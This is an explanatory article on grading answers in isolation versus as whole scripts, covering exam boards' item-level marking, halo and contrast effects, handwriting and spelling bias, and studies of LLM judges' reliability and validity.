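# Grading in isolation or as a whole, and how far evaluators are swayed by surface cues

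## What isolation removes from a grader's view, and how surface cues enter a score

Grading in isolation means scoring a piece of work, or one quality of it, while withholding related material from the evaluator. Examination boards do this when they scan a candidate's answers and send each one to a different examiner. Researchers do it when they ask people to rate single sentences of a translation, and software developers do it when they have a language model apply the criteria of a marking guide one at a time. They usually do this to keep an evaluator's general impression from influencing the individual marks. But it also removes information that an evaluator may need to tell good work from work that merely looks good.

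In an invented example, a four-mark physics answer is in untidy handwriting and ends in the wrong number. One examiner sees only this answer. The starting value is unexplained, the working is hard to read and the result is wrong, so the examiner gives 1 mark. A second examiner has all the candidate's answers to the paper, and can see that the starting value came from the previous question, where the candidate misread a scale. The physics after that is correct, so the second examiner gives 3 marks. However, this examiner has also just read five strong answers by the same candidate, which may have made it easier to find correct physics in the untidy working.

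So the higher mark could be better informed, more charitable, or both. In a marking experiment summarised in *Quality of Marking* (2014), a literature review by Ofqual, England's examinations regulator, some examiners liked having the whole script because it let them spot errors carried from one answer to another. Some also liked offsetting a generous mark on one question with a harsher one elsewhere, which they thought fairer overall.

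### The basic terms

A surface cue is a feature of the work that affects a score meant to measure something else. Untidy handwriting is one if it lowers a candidate's mark in physics. Whether a feature counts as a surface cue therefore depends on the score. Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, had trainee teachers rate learners' English essays in versions that differed only in spelling and punctuation errors. Lowering the spelling mark for these errors was part of the teachers' job, but the researchers counted it as bias if the errors lowered the mark for the support of arguments.

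A halo effect occurs when an impression from one part or quality of the work shifts the score for another, as when five strong answers lift the mark for the sixth. Examination researchers mostly use the term for the influence of a student's other answers. Writing researchers mostly use it for the influence of another quality of the same text. *Pursuing fair writing assessment* (Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a reader who mistakenly treats unrelated or weakly related features as connected. Cutting a script into separate answers can only help with the examination researchers' version, because bad spelling and good content still appear together in each answer.

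Halo is also hard to measure, because people who organise an essay well often have a good vocabulary too, and the two marks may correlate for that reason alone. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, therefore measured the correlation left among sub-scores after a statistical model had accounted for essay quality and rater habits. The leftover correlations for the same human raters still varied with the set-up, from .00 to .26 when the statistical model covered humans alone to .36 to .59 when it covered humans and language models together.

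Severity is an evaluator's consistent tendency to score lower or higher than others do. For example, an examiner who gives every essay two marks fewer than colleagues would is severe.

Reliability is how far scores would repeat with another evaluator or on another occasion. If a second examiner also gives the physics answer a 3, that is evidence of reliability. Validity is how far scores reflect the quality they should measure. If the 3 follows from the candidate's physics and would have been the same in neat handwriting, that is evidence of validity. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) gives the classical result that validity can be at most the square root of reliability. Scores with a reliability of 0.81 can thus correlate at most 0.90 with the quality they should measure, and they might not correlate with it at all. Efforts to raise reliability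 can even lower validity. A stricter mark scheme makes examiners agree more, but it can also deny high marks to a good answer that its writers didn't foresee.

### Four practices under one name

"Grading in isolation" covers at least four different arrangements, and each one withholds something different.

| Practice | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator misses |
|---|---|---|
| Showing only a piece of the work | One sentence of a translation, or one claim from a long answer | The surrounding text, which may settle what the piece means |
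| Showing all of it but asking about one criterion | The whole work | The other criteria, and any verdicts on them |
| Giving the pieces to different evaluators | One answer from each of many candidates | The same candidate's other answers |
| Showing one candidate's work without a rival's | One complete piece of work | A second piece to compare it with |

Of the ways to isolate a grader's judgments, asking about one criterion at a time withholds the least information. A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring work, and an LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares pieces of work. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) defines per-criterion grading as giving the judge one criterion at a time. In whole-rubric grading, the judge reads all the criteria at once and still returns a verdict on each. The judge sees the whole work in both cases, so separating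 the criteria can keep one verdict from influencing another but can't hide surface cues such as a clumsy style.

In what examination boards call item-level marking, a candidate's items (separately marked questions or part-questions) go to different examiners. This changes who judges the work as well as what they see. A single examiner could mark the same items in shuffled order and lose sight of the whole scripts just as thoroughly, but each candidate's mark would still depend on that examiner's severity. *Why Item Mark?* (Pinot de Moira, 2011), a paper from the English examination board AQA, describes clipping related items together so that an examiner can award follow-through marks for sound reasoning from an earlier wrong value. With the items clipped this way, the examiner would have seen the physics answer above together with the question before it.

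An examiner who marks one script at a time still has the previous script in mind, which can affect the next mark. In one of the experiments on such contrast effects that Meadows and Billington collected, student teachers gave average essays lower marks after a run of good essays than after a run of poor ones. Formal comparison deliberately gives the examiner a second piece of work to compare with the first. *A Review of Literature on Marking Reliability Research* (Tisi, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2013) reports assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt's argument that people are better at deciding which of two pieces is stronger than at placing one piece on a scale.

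### Two routes from a cue to a score

A surface cue can affect a score directly, when it is in the piece being graded. For example, an examiner might struggle with the handwriting in question 7 and mark that answer down. A cue can also carry over from other parts of the work. An examiner who struggled with the handwriting in questions 1 to 6 might decide the candidate is careless and mark question 7 down for that reason, even if it is legible.

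Splitting a script among examiners prevents carry-over, since nobody who marks question 7 has seen questions 1 to 6, but surface cues in an answer can still affect its own mark. Pinot de Moira concedes this for handwriting, which remains visible on a single anonymous item, though she suggests that one badly written answer might tire an examiner less than a whole script and so produce less bias. That is plausible, but there is also reason to expect more bias, because an examiner who has lost evidence of what the answer is worth will give more weight to what remains, including the handwriting.

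### An illustration with numbers

The calculation below is an illustration. Its inputs are made up, and its only purpose is to show the mechanism.

Suppose an evaluator has three things to go on when estimating the quality of an answer: a prior expectation of what answers are usually like, the evidence of substance in the answer, and a style cue such as neatness. Each has a precision, which is the inverse of its variance and expresses how far the evaluator can trust it. If the errors are independent, the best estimate is a weighted average in which

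weight on style = precision of style ÷ (precision of prior + precision of substance + precision of style).

Suppose the prior has precision 1 and the style cue, handwriting, has precision 0.5. When the evaluator sees the surrounding work, they can follow the reasoning well, and the evidence of substance has precision 2. The weight on style is then 0.5/3.5, or 0.14. Suppose that isolating the answer cuts the precision of the substance evidence to 0.5, because the evaluator can no longer tell where the starting value came from. The weight on style rises to 0.5/2, or 0.25, even though the handwriting and the evaluator's opinion of it haven't changed.

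When two answers have the same evidence of substance but their style suggests a four-mark difference, the evaluator scores them 0.57 marks apart in context and one mark apart in isolation. When the style is the same but the substance suggests a four-mark difference, the gap is about 2.3 marks in context and one mark in isolation. Isolation also raises the weight on the prior from 0.29 to 0.50, which pulls scores towards the average.

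Even a careful evaluator can be swayed by neatness. If neat candidates know slightly more physics on average, then neatness is weak evidence of knowledge, and relying on it when better evidence is scarce reduces the average error. But the mark should measure physics, so this makes it less valid for candidates who know their physics and write messily, even where the averages look fine.

The weight on style increases only if the examiner needs context to judge the piece. If the answer can be judged fully on its own, as with a multiple-choice item or a self-contained calculation, the precision of the substance evidence stays at 2 and the weight on style stays at 0.14. Isolation can also weaken the style cue, since one sentence reveals less about a writer's fluency than a page does. If isolation cut the precision of both the substance evidence and the style cue to a quarter, the weight on style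 would fall to 0.125/1.625, or about 0.08.

The sum so far leaves out carry-over, which is what people split work up to prevent. We can add it to the in-context case as a fourth ingredient, an impression from unrelated answers with precision 1. The total is then 4.5, and the weights are 0.11 on style and 0.22 on the impression, or 0.33 together. In isolation the impression disappears and style has a weight of 0.25. On these numbers, isolation more than doubles the weight on style but still lowers the combined weight of the two unwanted influences. If the impression had half the precision, the two arrangements would tie at 0.25. (If the impression came from the handwriting, the errors would no longer be independent and the simple formula would fail.) Which arrangement is better therefore depends on how strong the carry-over is and how much the piece relies on its context, and an experiment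 that measures only one of these cannot show which to prefer.

### Why evaluators can agree and be wrong

Many studies of marking report agreement between evaluators because it is relatively easy to measure, but agreement doesn't reveal a bias that the evaluators share. Meadows and Billington point out that reliability is unaffected if one person marks every script with the same bias, but drops if several markers have different biases. More generally, Tisi and colleagues cite the assessment researcher Paul Newton's point that reliability coefficients capture random error but not systematic error.

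A shared bias can even raise agreement between examiners. In a second made-up example, true quality varies across answers with variance 1, and each examiner adds independent random error with variance 0.5. The two examiners' scores then correlate at 1/1.5, or 0.67, and each examiner's scores correlate with true quality at 0.82. If both examiners also respond in the same way to handwriting that is unrelated to quality, adding a shared variance of 1, the correlation between their scores rises to 2/2.5, or 0.80, while each examiner's correlation with true quality falls to 0.63.

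Project Essay Grade, a scoring program from the 1960s, scored essays by counting surface features such as words, paragraphs and apostrophes, and ignored content. Tisi and colleagues report that its scores agreed with those of a group of human markers at least as well as individual markers' scores did. This could be because the human markers were themselves responding to length and polish, or because better writers write longer essays, and we can't tell which from the agreement alone.

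Correlations also don't show how severe a grader is. Sunkavalli had 12 LLM judges score 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. Their correlations with the human marks all fell between .47 and .56, but the most lenient judge's average mark was 219 points higher than the harshest judge's. Asking the same judge again made its score steadier, but not as accurate as a second trained human's. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that, for most agreement measures on rating-scale data, uncorrected LLM scores were most likely to produce false differences when agreement was at levels researchers conventionally call almost perfect.

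Checking an evaluator against human ratings leaves open which people's ratings to use. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one LLM judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the five crowdworkers. Each panel's combined ratings were reliable, so reliability could not show which panel was measuring the quality that mattered.

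A more direct test of validity is to change the work and see whether the score changes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims. Some edits altered only the wording or format, which a good judge should ignore. Others made the claim broader or more confident than its evidence allowed, which a good judge should notice. Seven LLM judges kept their verdict through 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it for only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The first figure alone doesn't show that the judges resist surface cues, because a judge that gave everything the same verdict would score perfectly on the harmless edits and zero on the rest.

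Consistent scores can also come from evaluators who lack the context to notice a difference, which is a particular concern in isolated grading. For example, two examiners who both see only the physics answer may well agree on 1 mark.

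## Examination papers split among examiners

Examination boards in England use item-level marking on a very large scale. In summer 2025, more than 1.3 million students wrote over 17 million scripts for GCSEs, which most students take at 16, and for AS and A levels, which follow over the next two years. Examiners now mark most of these papers on screen (Ofqual, 2025), so a board can easily send different parts of a script to different people.

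### How a board divides a script

After an examination, the school posts the scripts to the exam board, which cuts off their spines and scans the pages. The scanners can process 4 million sheets an hour, according to Dickens's *Inside the exams factory*, a 2025 guide for the newspaper Schools Week. For item-level marking, software then splits the scanned pages into items, often along the answer spaces printed in the question paper, and assigns them to examiners at random. An examiner assigned to question 7 sees one candidate's answer to it after another, but nothing else those candidates wrote.

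Splitting a paper sometimes cuts off part of an answer. A candidate who runs out of room may finish in the margin or on a spare page, outside the area shown on the examiner's screen. Ofqual's *Review of Quality of Marking in Exams* (2014) lists unmarked parts of answers among the known errors of on-screen marking.

Boards can preserve some context by clipping related items together, which lets examiners award follow-through marks. But the board must choose which items to group before marking starts, so clipping mostly preserves links the question-setters planned. If a candidate explains an abbreviation in question 3 and uses it again in question 9, the examiner for question 9 probably won't see the explanation.

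Boards check examiners using "seeds", which are real answers that senior examiners choose before marking begins and give an agreed "definitive" mark. The software slips these answers into each examiner's work without identifying them. About one answer in twenty is a seed (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, *Marking consistency metrics*, 2016). An examiner who strays too far from the definitive mark must stop marking that item while a team leader reviews the problem, but can carry on with other items (Ofqual, *Exam marking*, 2018). For long answers, some boards instead have a second examiner mark a sample independently and compare the two marks. Seeding remains the usual check for on-screen marking (Ofqual, *How GCSE and A Level marking works*, 2026).

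### How much marking is split

In summer 2012, exam boards had 54% of scripts marked whole and 45% marked by item, according to Ofqual's *Review of Literature on Item-level Marking Research* (2014). AQA, Pearson Edexcel and WJEC split many of the scripts they marked on screen, while OCR, the International Baccalaureate (IB) and two other boards gave each script to a single examiner.

More recent figures are less exact. Rhead and colleagues wrote in 2016 that boards distributed most on-screen marking by item, and Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira found the same when they updated *Marking consistency metrics* with data from summer 2017. Dickens writes, drawing on a 2022 Ofqual survey, that nine in ten examiners mark online and typically handle individual questions. If nine-tenths of scripts are marked on screen and boards split more than half of those, item-level marking covers at least 45% of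 all scripts, and probably much more. In 2025 Ofqual said only that boards mark online by item or by whole paper "depending on the type of paper".

Essay subjects are the main exception. Ofqual said in 2018 that examiners tend to mark whole scripts on screen where students write longer answers. According to IB (2020), the IB still marked most of its examinations as whole papers but split some, including a physics paper and an economics paper, into groups of related questions.

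### Why several examiners might be better than one

Pinot de Moira's main argument for splitting scripts is statistical. If every answer has a true mark, any departure from it is an error. An examiner who is too lenient on one item will probably be too lenient on others, so the errors add up when one person marks the whole script. If a different examiner marks each item, lenient and severe errors partly cancel out.

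Rhead and colleagues give the general formula:

variance of the error in the script total = sum of the item error variances + sum of the covariances between items.

The covariances are positive if an examiner who overmarks one item tends to overmark the next. For split scripts, Rhead and colleagues set them to zero, since different people made the errors. (They note that this fails if one person marks several of the items and is consistently lenient or severe.)

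In a made-up example with ten items, examiners differ in severity with a standard deviation of 0.5 mark per item, and every item mark contains independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 mark. When one examiner marks the whole script, the same severity applies ten times, so its standard deviation over the script is 5 marks and its variance is 25. The random errors are independent, so their variances add up to 10. The total variance is 35, so the standard deviation of the error is 5.9 marks.

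With ten examiners, the severities are independent too. Their variances add up to 10 × 0.25, or 2.5, and the random errors again contribute 10. The total variance is 12.5, so the standard deviation is 3.5 marks.

Suppose that all the examiners also take off 0.3 marks per item for untidy handwriting. An untidy candidate then loses 3 marks no matter how the board divides the script.

| Who marks the ten items | Standard deviation of the error | Correlation between two independent markings | Marks lost to untidy handwriting |
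|---|---|---|---|
| One examiner | 5.9 | 0.74 | 3 |
| Two examiners, five items each | 4.7 | 0.82 | 3 |
| Five examiners, two clipped items each | 3.9 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Ten examiners | 3.5 | 0.89 | 3 |

The correlations are based on the assumptions that true totals have a standard deviation of 10 marks, that half the candidates write untidily regardless of what they know, and that the board shares the scripts among many examiners. Under these assumptions, clipping items in pairs loses little of the gain in reliability. Even two examiners are noticeably better than one, which Pinot de Moira also found in her illustration.

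The untidy candidate does benefit from the split. With the handwriting penalty and other errors combined, the typical distance from the true mark falls from 6.6 marks to 4.6. But this candidate is still 3 marks behind an equally good candidate with neat handwriting, and the penalty now makes up 42% of the average squared error, up from 20%. If examiners penalised handwriting by different amounts, splitting would average out those differences but leave the average penalty in place. Pinot de Moira's argument concerns errors that fall on both sides of the true mark, so she warned that boards must minimise systematic biases when they train examiners.

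Examiners on a real paper can share an error of this kind. For *Marking consistency studies* (Ofqual, 2018), Holmes, Morin and colleagues recruited up to eight examiners for each of 23 papers and had all the examiners on a paper mark the same 100 scripts. On one AS history paper, the other examiners' marks were higher than those of the principal examiner, who sets the standard, by an average of 11.2% of the available marks. Perhaps the principal examiner had drifted and the others hadn't. Either way, dividing the scripts among the other examiners would not have changed the average gap.

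### When the same examiners marked both ways

When Ofqual reviewed the research in 2014, it found very few studies that tested item-level marking on real scripts. The most informative was an internal Cambridge Assessment study by Black and Curcin. They had 12 examiners mark 50 scripts from one examination both as whole scripts and item by item. Half the examiners started with whole scripts and half with items, so that practice wouldn't favour either arrangement.

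Black and Curcin found signs of a halo effect when examiners marked whole scripts, but not when they marked item by item. Item-level marking also seemed to eliminate the most extreme differences between the grade a script received and its definitive grade. But the two arrangements produced very similar marks overall, and candidates were no more likely to get the correct grade under item-level marking.

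Removing the worst errors didn't produce more correct grades, as extreme errors were rare and most wrong grades can occur without one. Rhead and colleagues calculated that candidates are less likely to receive the definitive grade when their marks are near a grade boundary, where a one-mark error can change the grade. Item-level marking could therefore spare a few candidates a very wrong result without much changing the overall proportion of correct grades.

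The design also limits how far the grade result applies to ordinary item-level marking. As Ofqual describes it, every examiner marked every script both ways. This changed what examiners could see while marking, but a candidate's ten or twenty marks could still all come from one person. So although the comparison is a good test for halo effects, it is a poor test of the benefit of splitting a script among many examiners.

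Black and Curcin found that examiners who were lenient or severe tended to be so on particular questions, and seldom across a whole script. In the ten-item example, this would remove most of the advantage of splitting. If each examiner's severity varied independently from question to question, a single examiner's errors would partly cancel, and the standard deviation would be 3.5 marks whether one person marked the script or ten did. If half the variance in severity were general and half specific to the question, one examiner's error would have a standard deviation of 4.9 marks, so splitting would still help, but much less than with the original figure of 5.9.

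One of Black and Curcin's results seems to favour whole scripts. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of the consistency of test scores, was 0.795 for whole-script marking and 0.752 for item-level marking. Ofqual took this as a sign that examiners may be slightly more consistent when they mark whole scripts.

However, halo raises alpha. Alpha is high when candidates who do well on one item also do well on the others, and halo pulls a candidate's marks towards each other. An examiner who read only the first answer on each script and copied its mark to all the other items would get a perfect alpha of 1. For a paper with ten items of equal variance,

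alpha = 10r ÷ (1 + 9r),

where r is the average correlation between items. An alpha of 0.752 then requires an average correlation of 0.23, and an alpha of 0.795 requires 0.28. So on such a paper, a halo effect that raised the average correlation by just 0.05 would account for the whole difference.

That doesn't prove halo was responsible. The examiners also said that item-level marking was boring and could lead to lapses in attention, and careless errors would lower alpha too. Alpha compares a candidate's marks with each other, so we can't use it to determine whether examiners became less accurate or merely stopped carrying impressions from one answer to the next. A comparison with marks from independent examiners would be more useful.

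### Boards that changed their marking

Wheadon and Pinot de Moira used live examination data from two A level geography papers, which AQA moved from whole-script to item-level marking and back again over three years. Reliability appeared to improve with item-level marking, especially for the strongest candidates. Because AQA reversed the change, the researchers could compare item-level marking with whole-script marking both before and after it, which is better than a simple before-and-after comparison. But the candidates and questions also changed each year, and item-level marking changes both what an examiner sees and how many examiners contribute to a candidate's total, so the data can't easily separate these effects.

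It isn't clear why strong candidates should benefit most. Examiners may disagree more about their answers, since all of them would give a blank page zero but a long, ambitious answer might reasonably get 14 or 18.

Pearson Edexcel's pilots in 2003 and 2004 are harder to interpret, because the board introduced on-screen marking and split scripts by item at the same time. Examiners marked some scripts whole on paper and others by item on screen, and a second examiner then re-marked a sample. In the 2003 pilot, agreement was high on the maths papers with either method. In English, the correlation between first and second marks for the foundation paper was 71% on screen and 82% on paper, while for the more advanced paper it was 91% on screen and 70% on paper.

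In 2004, with more English scripts, on-screen marking did better than paper marking at both levels, by 94% to 80% for foundation papers and 92% to 76% for higher ones. However, the scripts that examiners marked twice on screen came from different examinations than those they marked twice on paper, which could also explain the difference. The software may also have contributed, since it adds up the marks and so prevents most clerical errors. Ofqual concluded that on-screen marking by item was at least as reliable as marking on paper, but that nobody could say how much of any improvement came from splitting the scripts.

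### How much reliability the split adds

Holmes and colleagues later estimated the effect of splitting a script among several examiners. Every examiner in their study had marked every item, so the researchers could construct the totals that item-level marking would have produced. For each item on a script, they picked one of the examiners' marks at random, then summed these marks. They repeated this 50 times and compared the spread of errors in these totals with that in the real whole-script totals.

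Splitting reduced the standard deviation by 10.1% on average. The table gives the results by subject, with the spread for whole scripts averaged over each subject's papers.

| Subject | Spread of whole-script marks around the principal examiner's (standard deviation, % of available marks) | Reduction from splitting |
|---|---|---|
| GCSE mathematics | 1.9 | 2.3% |
| GCSE biology | 4.2 | 4.6% |
| GCSE English language | 7.9 | 15.1% |
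| A level economics | 8.6 | 10.6% |
| GCSE English literature | 11.0 | 12.8% |
| AS history | 12.6 | 9.4% |
| AS English literature | 13.0 | 12.9% |

This is far below the 40% reduction in the ten-item example. With the same total error per item, a 10.1% reduction would mean that examiners differ in general severity by only about 0.18 mark per item, not 0.5. That fits Black and Curcin's finding that severity is mostly specific to the question. It also fits a simulation by Rhead and colleagues, which assumed that errors on different items are independent and produced script totals that agreed closely with real data from whole-script marking. If examiners had been strongly lenient or severe throughout a script, the real totals should have been more spread out than the simulated ones.

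Splitting papers helps most in the subjects where examiners disagree most, which are also where boards are most likely to keep scripts whole. Even in those subjects, most of the disagreement would remain after a split. In AS history, for instance, the standard deviation would fall from 12.6% of the available marks to about 11.4%. The 2018 update by Rhead and colleagues, based on a live system that already split most on-screen marking, put the probability of receiving the definitive grade at 0.96 for one mathematics qualification but only 0.52 for one in English language and literature.

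The simulation also leaves out any accuracy that examiners might lose by marking items in isolation. Holmes and colleagues let examiners mark script by script or item by item, but everyone had access to the complete scripts, so the simulated totals reuse marks from people who could look up an earlier answer. If losing that access made the typical error on each item 11% larger, the average gain of 10.1% would disappear. No one has measured whether losing access increases the error. The increase is probably close to zero for a self-contained maths question, but it might not be for an essay that builds on an earlier answer.

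The simulation also leaves out some benefits of splitting papers. It breaks up any impression peculiar to one examiner, but if a brilliant first answer had made all the examiners generous, the simulated totals would still include that generosity. Boards have also told Ofqual that examiners who mark all of one school's scripts tend to spread the marks over the full range, which would lower marks at a very strong school and raise them at a weak one. Mixing answers from many schools would prevent this, though Ofqual knew of no study that had tested the claim.

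### Why some examiners want the whole script

Some of Black and Curcin's examiners said they liked whole scripts because they could trace errors carried forward, offset generous marks, and see how well the candidate knew the subject. These arguments differ in strength.

The best reason to show examiners more of the script is that an error in one answer can carry into another. But clipping handles these errors when the board has foreseen which answers are connected, and the examiner still doesn't need to see the unrelated ones.

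The variance formula supports the argument about offsetting. An examiner who marks question 4 generously and compensates by marking question 8 harshly creates a negative covariance, which makes the script total more accurate. In the ten-item example with no general severity, a covariance of −0.05 between each pair of items would reduce the standard deviation from 3.5 marks to 2.8. Examiners who split a script can't offset deliberately, because none of them knows how generous the others have been. But offsetting makes the individual item marks less accurate, and it only helps the total if examiners can recognise their own generosity and correct it by about the right amount.

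Knowing how able the candidate is seems the weakest reason. It would help an examiner guess what an unclear answer meant, often correctly. But if good answers elsewhere also raise the mark for question 7, the candidate gets credit for them twice, while a candidate who wrote the same answer on a weaker script gets a lower mark for it.

The Royal Historical Society told Ofqual that teachers worried that examiners of split scripts would find it harder to "take an effective overall view". Ofqual called these fears misplaced, arguing that an undefined holistic judgment would make marking less reliable. That is reasonable if the mark scheme rewards each question separately, but it does not settle whether marking the questions separately captures everything the examination should measure, which is a matter of validity. If a history paper is supposed to reward a consistent understanding of a period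 across several answers, someone has to read those answers together. The board could make that understanding an explicit criterion, so that the holistic judgment would no longer be undefined.

Examiners and boards also disagree about how item-level marking affects concentration. Boards expect examiners who mark one item in large batches to become more reliable as they get to know the mark scheme and the range of answers. Black and Curcin's examiners agreed that they marked faster and thought they applied the scheme more consistently, but some reported boredom and complacency. Marking whole scripts was more interesting, but the mark scheme took longer to learn. Black and Curcin suggested a flexible approach to help examiners keep their concentration.

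### Handwriting and other cues within an answer

These studies measure carry-over between items and agreement between examiners, but not how far examiners rely on surface cues within an item. None of them compared neat and untidy versions of the same answer, or correctly and incorrectly spelled ones, as experiments on essays have done. When Black and Curcin found no halo in item-level marking, they showed that examiners had stopped using the candidate's other answers. Those examiners could still have been relying on handwriting as much as before, or more.

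Seeds wouldn't reveal such a bias if senior examiners shared it. They set the definitive mark after reading the same handwriting, so their mark for an untidy seed may already include a penalty. An examiner who applied the same penalty would appear accurate, and one who ignored the handwriting would appear slightly lenient.

Item-level marking could reduce reliance on surface cues if boards used it to match answers with specialists. A history paper may cover many periods, and an examiner who knows the period well can judge a difficult answer on more than its fluency or neatness. In 2014, Ofqual urged boards to send questions to examiners with the right expertise, and noted that they had not yet done so.

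A direct test would need the same answers copied out in neat and untidy handwriting. Some examiners would mark them within whole scripts and others as separate items, with the same mark scheme and the same number of examiners per script. If untidy handwriting lost more marks in the separate items, that would show that marking answers in isolation makes examiners rely more on handwriting.

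## Essays: handwriting, spelling and separate criteria

Researchers have studied the effect of handwriting on essay marks since the 1920s, often by copying out the same text in different handwriting so that content can't explain a difference in the marks.

In 1976 Markham asked 45 teachers and 36 student teachers to rate descriptive paragraphs that varied in both content and handwriting. Paragraphs in better handwriting got consistently higher scores whatever their content, and the teachers' age and experience made no significant difference. Meadows and Billington, who review the experiment, report that the effect of handwriting was statistically significant but don't give its size. In a 1927 experiment, James had teachers mark four average compositions by high-school students, two in good handwriting and two in poor, then mark them again two months later with the handwriting reversed. The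 legible versions scored 9 points higher, presumably out of 100, which gives some idea of how large the effect can be.

The penalty can also depend on who the marker thinks wrote the essay. Bull and Stevens gave 72 raters, mostly schoolteachers, the same essay in typescript, good handwriting or poor handwriting, with a photograph of the supposed author. Handwriting affected the ratings when the photograph showed a woman, but not when it showed a man.

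Professional examiners seem to be less swayed by handwriting. Massey found no relationship between untidiness and the marks that A level English literature examiners awarded, and Baird found no handwriting bias in A level chemistry or English literature. Meadows and Billington conclude that experienced examiners are, on balance, not susceptible to this bias, perhaps because they have detailed mark schemes and meet to agree on standards. Six A level geography examiners who thought aloud while marking commented on language or handwriting 86 times, but only ten of those comments contributed to an overall judgment outside the marks for communication. However, thinking aloud only captures influences that examiners notice.

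Having candidates type their essays would remove handwriting, but several studies have found that markers are harsher on typed work. Craig had four expert raters score 40 essays, some originals and some copied out neatly, messily or on a word processor. The word-processed essays scored lower, perhaps because errors stand out more in print. Legibility made no difference.

Telling markers to ignore surface errors doesn't reliably work either. Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, cite a 1966 experiment by Scannell and Marshall in which errors of spelling, grammar and punctuation often lowered essay scores even when graders were told to mark only content.

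### Altered scripts from a chemistry exam

A later experiment used a 60-mark GCSE chemistry paper. The judges were six members of the panel that set the paper's grade boundaries, a job that involves judging whole scripts. The researcher prepared two versions of each of 40 scripts, making one kind of change in each group of ten. Both versions had the same total under the mark scheme, and the same volunteer copied out both so that handwriting couldn't affect the comparison.

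The judges ranked scripts in packs of four by overall quality. They could not see the marks and were told not to re-mark the scripts. Each judge saw both versions of every script, in different packs, without knowing there were two. A statistical model then turned the rankings into a scale of perceived quality, which the researcher converted into marks.

| Difference between the two versions | Advantage in perceived quality (marks out of 60) |
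|---|---|
| Better spelling, grammar and punctuation | 1.1 |
| Wrong answers instead of blanks | 2.1 |
| More marks from hard questions, fewer from easy ones | 1.4 |
| More marks from questions an examiner considered "good chemistry" | 1.6 |

The effect of better English is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 2.4 marks, and it varied between scripts by more than chance would explain. Some judges agreed that English shouldn't count in chemistry but recognised that it might be hard to ignore.

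The result for blanks is clearer and more relevant to grading in isolation. A blank and a wrong answer both earn zero, so an examiner who adds up marks item by item gives a candidate nothing for guessing wrongly. The judges who ranked whole scripts gave that candidate the equivalent of two extra marks. Chambers and Cunningham (2022), in *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, list missing answers with handwriting and spelling among the features that might improperly influence such judgments. The advantage arises only because judges form an impression of the whole script, though some of it could be deserved, since a wrong answer may show partial knowledge that the mark scheme doesn't reward.

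We can't learn much about this by asking judges what they look for. According to *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements*, judges in pilot exercises said they used missing answers to tell scripts apart, and they seldom mentioned superficial features. But a judge who is influenced by spelling may not realise it or may not want to admit it.

### The influence of the previous essay

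In the 1990s Spear had practising teachers mark genuine science reports to test for contrast effects between candidates. The effects occurred, though Spear had expected them to be less likely than with essays. Good reports got better marks after weaker work than before it, and poor reports got worse marks after stronger work. Two contrasting pieces had more influence than one. Meadows and Billington give the direction of these effects but not their size. Spear concluded that reading several pieces before starting to mark, as many teachers do, probably isn't enough to protect the first few from contrast effects.

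A brilliant essay can make the next one look worse even when markers score style, originality and grammar separately, which leaves less room for a vague comparison between essays. Hughes, Keeling and Tuck found in 1980 that markers were just as susceptible to this contrast with separate criteria as with a single overall score. Neither explicit warnings nor model essays removed the effect in later experiments.

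### When one marker fills in the whole rubric

Rezaei and Lovorn tested whether a rubric would stop markers from being swayed by the mechanics of writing, such as spelling and grammar. They wrote two essays on economic globalisation. One was fluent but largely failed to answer the question, while the other answered every part but contained 20 errors. The markers were business students and education students, and many of the education students were already teachers. Each marked one essay out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one. Mechanics counted for only 10 of the rubric's 100 points.

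| Criterion (maximum points) | Fluent essay that missed the question | Essay with errors that answered it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation and clarity (25) | 16.55 | 13.52 |
| Synthesis of argument (25) | 17.86 | 15.43 |
| Goals and implications of globalisation (25) | 18.15 | 16.05 |
| Citation of sources (15) | 8.65 | 9.29 |
| Mechanics (10) | 7.00 | 4.47 |
| Total (100) | 68.21 | 58.77 |

The fluent essay scored 9.4 points higher, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, and nearly three-quarters of that gap came from criteria other than mechanics. Some of this is fair, since structural errors can make an essay less clear. But the fluent essay also scored 2.1 points higher, or nearly half a standard deviation, on understanding globalisation, where Rezaei and Lovorn had expected a low score.

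The fluent essay cited no sources but still averaged 8.65 out of 15 for citations. Some markers may have given default points because the question hadn't asked for citations. At least one marker awarded 22 out of 15, and most had no training with this rubric.

The rubric doesn't seem to have improved validity or reduced the advantage of fluent writing. Education students favoured the fluent essay by 6.8 points without the rubric and by 9.5 with it. Business students favoured the essay that answered the question by 5.3 points without the rubric, but by only 0.8 with it. Reliability got worse, because markers agreed less when they had the rubric. The standard deviation of their scores rose from between 10 and 13 points to between 14 and 15.

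This experiment has weaknesses that the handwriting experiments avoid. The two essays differed in content as well as in surface, so the result depends on Rezaei and Lovorn's own judgment of which deserved the higher mark. Everyone used the rubric second, after settling on a mark. The breakdown by criterion covers 467 gradings, although the four groups add up to only 336 people. Still, the experiment shows that markers using a rubric can score spelling separately, for 10 points, and also let it affect the other 90.

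### One overall score or several

Researchers call a single overall score holistic and a set of criterion scores analytic. Studies have long compared the two without establishing which is more reliable. In 1939 Cast had 12 examiners mark 40 English essays by four methods, and found analytic marking the most reliable, with general impression a close second. But in a 2000 trial with school English tests, the markers who used an analytic method gave lower and more erratic marks than the other groups. Analytic marking is also slower. Pilliner found that four quick impression markers together were more reliable than one analytic marker, for about the same total hours.

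*Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework* (Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick, 2026) compared holistic and analytic grading of undergraduate essays over four years. Two assessors marked each essay independently, using a holistic rubric for 212 essays and an analytic rubric for 62. Each assessor gave every essay both a holistic and an analytic score, and the two scores did not differ significantly. Experienced assessors agreed more closely with the final grade than less experienced ones.

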